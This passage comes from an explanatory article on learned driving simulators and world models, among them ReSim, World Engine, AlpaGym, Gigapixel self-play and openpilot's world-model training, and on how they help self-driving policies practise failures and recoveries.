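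The ReSim paper measures how far the car's movement in generated video differed from the requested path, using recordings from a dataset that the model had not trained on. Vista had an error of 1.89, and ReSim had 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real video had an error of 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect. These tests used normal, expert paths. There was no real video to compare with for bad actions, so people judged the generated videos and preferred ReSim's for both realism and how well they followed the command.

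Another test used 300 difficult scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. Each policy alone scored about 47 or 48. ReSim generated a video of what would follow each plan, a second network scored the videos, and the car took the plan with the higher score. This raised the result to 74.1, or 69.7 without the CARLA clips. Averaging the two plans gave 66.8, and always choosing the better plan would have given 94.2. The simulated mistakes helped, but the model still often picked the wrong plan. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy inside ReSim.

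*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that existing models are still too optimistic and struggle to predict how collisions unfold. It presents a model intended to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, tested on sensor data from a real van with staged pedestrian crossings. *AD-R1* (2026) addresses the bias through sampling. In each round of training, 80 per cent of the examples come from safe real driving and 20 per cent from synthetic failures. Collisions with moving road users make up 40 per cent of those failures.

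### Practice on the scenes that go wrong

World Engine uses reconstructed streets for reinforcement learning. It first trains a policy by imitation and runs the policy's plans against recorded traffic in a simple simulator to find scenes where the policy hits something or leaves the road. It then rebuilds those scenes with Gaussian splatting, and a separate learned model generates new behaviour for the other road users, such as a sudden cut-in. One recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations.

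The policy then practises in these scenes. In simplified form, training maximises

E[total reward] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the reward covers safety, comfort and progress. KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original π₀, and β sets how much that costs. The penalty keeps the policy from forgetting ordinary driving. The software gives priority to moments when the car fails or nearly fails. As in *RaC*, the practice targets the learner's own mistakes, but nobody has to demonstrate the correction.

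The team also applied the method to a production system trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In a company simulator with over 10,000 scenes, collisions fell by up to 45.5 per cent. That is a large reduction for a policy that was already strong, though it is the best of several results.

A second widely repeated figure needs more care. The project's web page, OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, equates the benefit to 14 times more pre-training data, and KE:SAI's *Talks* repeats this next to the 45 per cent. The paper gives a figure of about ten times, which the team obtained by extending a trend line. In direct measurements on the public nuPlan data, the extra training helped much more than doubling the recordings. The 45 per cent and 14-times figures therefore come from different systems.

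The production policy also drove about 200 kilometres on real roads without a takeover, but this distance is too short to confirm the improvement seen in simulation. A system that averaged one takeover every 500 kilometres would drive that far without one two times in three, and a system that averaged one every 100 kilometres would still do so about one time in seven.

NVIDIA has released tools for similar training. Its simulator AlpaSim redraws the camera images from the car's simulated position at every step (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). AlpaGym connects AlpaSim to reinforcement learning, so that a policy trains on the consequences of its own braking and steering. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduces AlpaGym without reporting any results. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, the software is in early development and supports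 one model, which has 10 billion parameters.

AlpaGym's standard algorithm, GRPO, runs the policy several times from the same start and reinforces what it did in the runs that scored above the group's average. This works poorly for recoveries that almost never succeed. If a policy recovers from a certain slide 5 per cent of the time and the reward counts only success, about two in three groups of eight runs will contain no successes. Every score in such a group equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

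Camera policies still leave the road often in AlpaSim. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports an off-road rate of 24 per cent after imitation and 12 per cent after reinforcement learning. The design of a policy can also limit what it learns from practice. *AXE* (2026) describes a policy that trained in 1,761 AlpaSim scenes but chooses from a fixed set of 8,192 paths taken from recorded driving. Reinforcement learning can only change which of these paths the policy picks, so the policy cannot learn a recovery that is missing from the set.

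### Self-play through a camera

Realistic rendering is too slow for the billions of steps that self-play needs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* introduced Gigapixel, a simulator that draws boxes much as RAP does, but about 4,000 times faster. Training has three stages:

1. A small teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, as in GIGAFLOW, over 25 billion steps.
2. A camera-based student drives every vehicle in the simulated scenes. From each state it reaches, the software starts a copy of the simulation and lets the teacher drive on. The teacher's path becomes the student's label.
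3. Engineers freeze the part of the student that plans, and train the part that processes images until a real photograph gives the same features as a drawing of that scene.

The second stage is DAgger with many learners at once. The team compared it with simpler training in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built with Gaussian splatting. All four students in the table have the same design and output a single path.

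| Training | Driving score in HUGSIM |
|---|---|
| Cloning human drivers from real images | 20.7 |
| Behaviour cloning in Gigapixel | 18.6 |
| DAgger, student drives one car | 30.1 |
| DAgger, student drives every car | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from labelling the student's own states, which raised the score by 11.5 points over cloning in the same simulator. Letting the student drive all the cars added another 3.1 points.

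The gain was smaller for a stronger student that chooses among 64 candidate paths. The self-play version scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 after cloning human drivers and 38.1 when the cloned version also trained on SimScale's data. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the cloned student scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6. The team's explanation is that the cloned student drove fast enough to get away, while the self-play student gave way and got stuck. When the cloned student crashed, it was going 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with 1.95 for the self-play student, or about seven times the kinetic energy.

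On the two-stage NAVSIM test, self-play raised this student's score from 59.4 to 63.5 when starting at displaced positions, but lowered it from 80.9 to 77.8 when starting at the recorded positions. SimScale's data improved both scores, to 64.6 and 84.2 respectively.

### How openpilot learned to return to its lane

Comma.ai's openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that drivers add to production cars. The company's interest in learned simulators goes back to *Learning a Driving Simulator* (Santana and Hotz, 2016), which trained a network to predict road video and left control of the car for later work. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that the company has since used to train policies for customers' cars.

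The older one estimates how far away each pixel in a recorded image is, moves the pixels to where they would appear from the new position, and fills the gaps. This avoids NVIDIA's assumption of flat ground, but the other cars don't react, night scenes show false lighting, and the car usually has to stay within 4 metres of the recording. Image errors can also reveal the label, as the leaning lamp posts did in NVIDIA's images. To make the label harder to infer from these errors, the team adds noise that limits how much information passes from the images to the policy.

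The newer simulator is a world model with 500 million adjustable numbers, trained on 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours. It receives the last two seconds of driving and also one second from later in the same recording. Because the model has the recorded car's later position, it can predict a path that leads there even if the simulated car has drifted. Training then proceeds in a loop:

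1. The policy chooses how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate.
2. A separate vehicle model calculates the car's new position, with effects such as wind and delayed steering.
3. The world model generates the view from there.
4. It also predicts a path to the later recorded position, and the software converts this path into the action the policy should have taken.
5. The policy trains on that action, but the car continues from where the policy's own action took it.

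The result resembles DAgger with an expert that knows what will happen next. Such an expert may choose actions the policy can't predict, such as a lane change the driver made for reasons of their own. The team therefore gives the policy a signal before each lane change.

Goff and colleagues tested the world model by forcing the simulated car half a metre off its path in 1,500 runs. The generated video showed the car moving sideways, but less than commanded, so even at this small offset the model shifted the view towards normal driving.

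Three policies were tested in MetaDrive, a separate simulator. In 24 tests, the car started with a small offset and had to settle where a human would drive in the lane. In 20 others, it had to complete a lane change.

| Test | Cloned from recordings | Trained with shifted images | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
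| Error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy predicted the recordings most accurately but drove the worst. The world model did no better than shifted images in these tests, though it is expected to help in scenes that shifting handles badly. The tests used small offsets and covered only steering.

The company then gave both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. Users had openpilot switched on for 48.1 per cent of the distance driven with the shifted-image policy and 52.5 per cent with the world-model policy. This shows that both policies were good enough for people to use on real roads, but it does not measure recovery, because drivers switch the system on and off for many reasons and a conventional controller handled the speed.

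### Pictures without tyres

Most of these simulators, including openpilot's, calculate the car's movement separately from the image. ReSim takes a future path as input instead of steering and pedal commands, so it can draw a swerve that no real tyres could produce. Practising skids in these simulators would therefore also require a tyre model.

Camera views of a spin might be relatively easy to generate if the recording car had cameras on all sides. A car rotating at 60 degrees per second points far off course within a second but stays fairly close to its old path, so those cameras have already photographed what the spinning car's front camera would see. With only forward-facing cameras, the software would have to invent most of the scenery. A world model trained on ordinary driving would have the further problem that its training data contains few examples of the view sweeping sideways at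 speed. None of the studies in this section reports generating views of a spin from recordings made with cameras on all sides.

### What other companies disclose

Companies have said much more about the scenes they generate than about the results of using them. In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and laser data for events Waymo's cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado, and for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Wayve's GAIA-2, from March 2025, generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. In October 2025, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described a learned simulator that produces camera views in response to a policy's actions. Engineers can use generated snow to test whether a policy recognises a slippery road and slows down.

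Chinese companies give similar accounts. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes turning one recorded encounter at a junction into hundreds or thousands of training scenes, and generating extreme weather. China Daily's *World models new driver for auto autonomy* reports that Huawei's ADS 4.0, which is already in customers' cars, relies on a cloud-based "world engine" to generate scenarios. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after practice in the company's world model, but these were also measured in simulated scenes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that internal road testers noticed better driving, but gives no numbers.

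US companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but not skids that end without one. No company appears to have published how often its cars skid or how often they recover.
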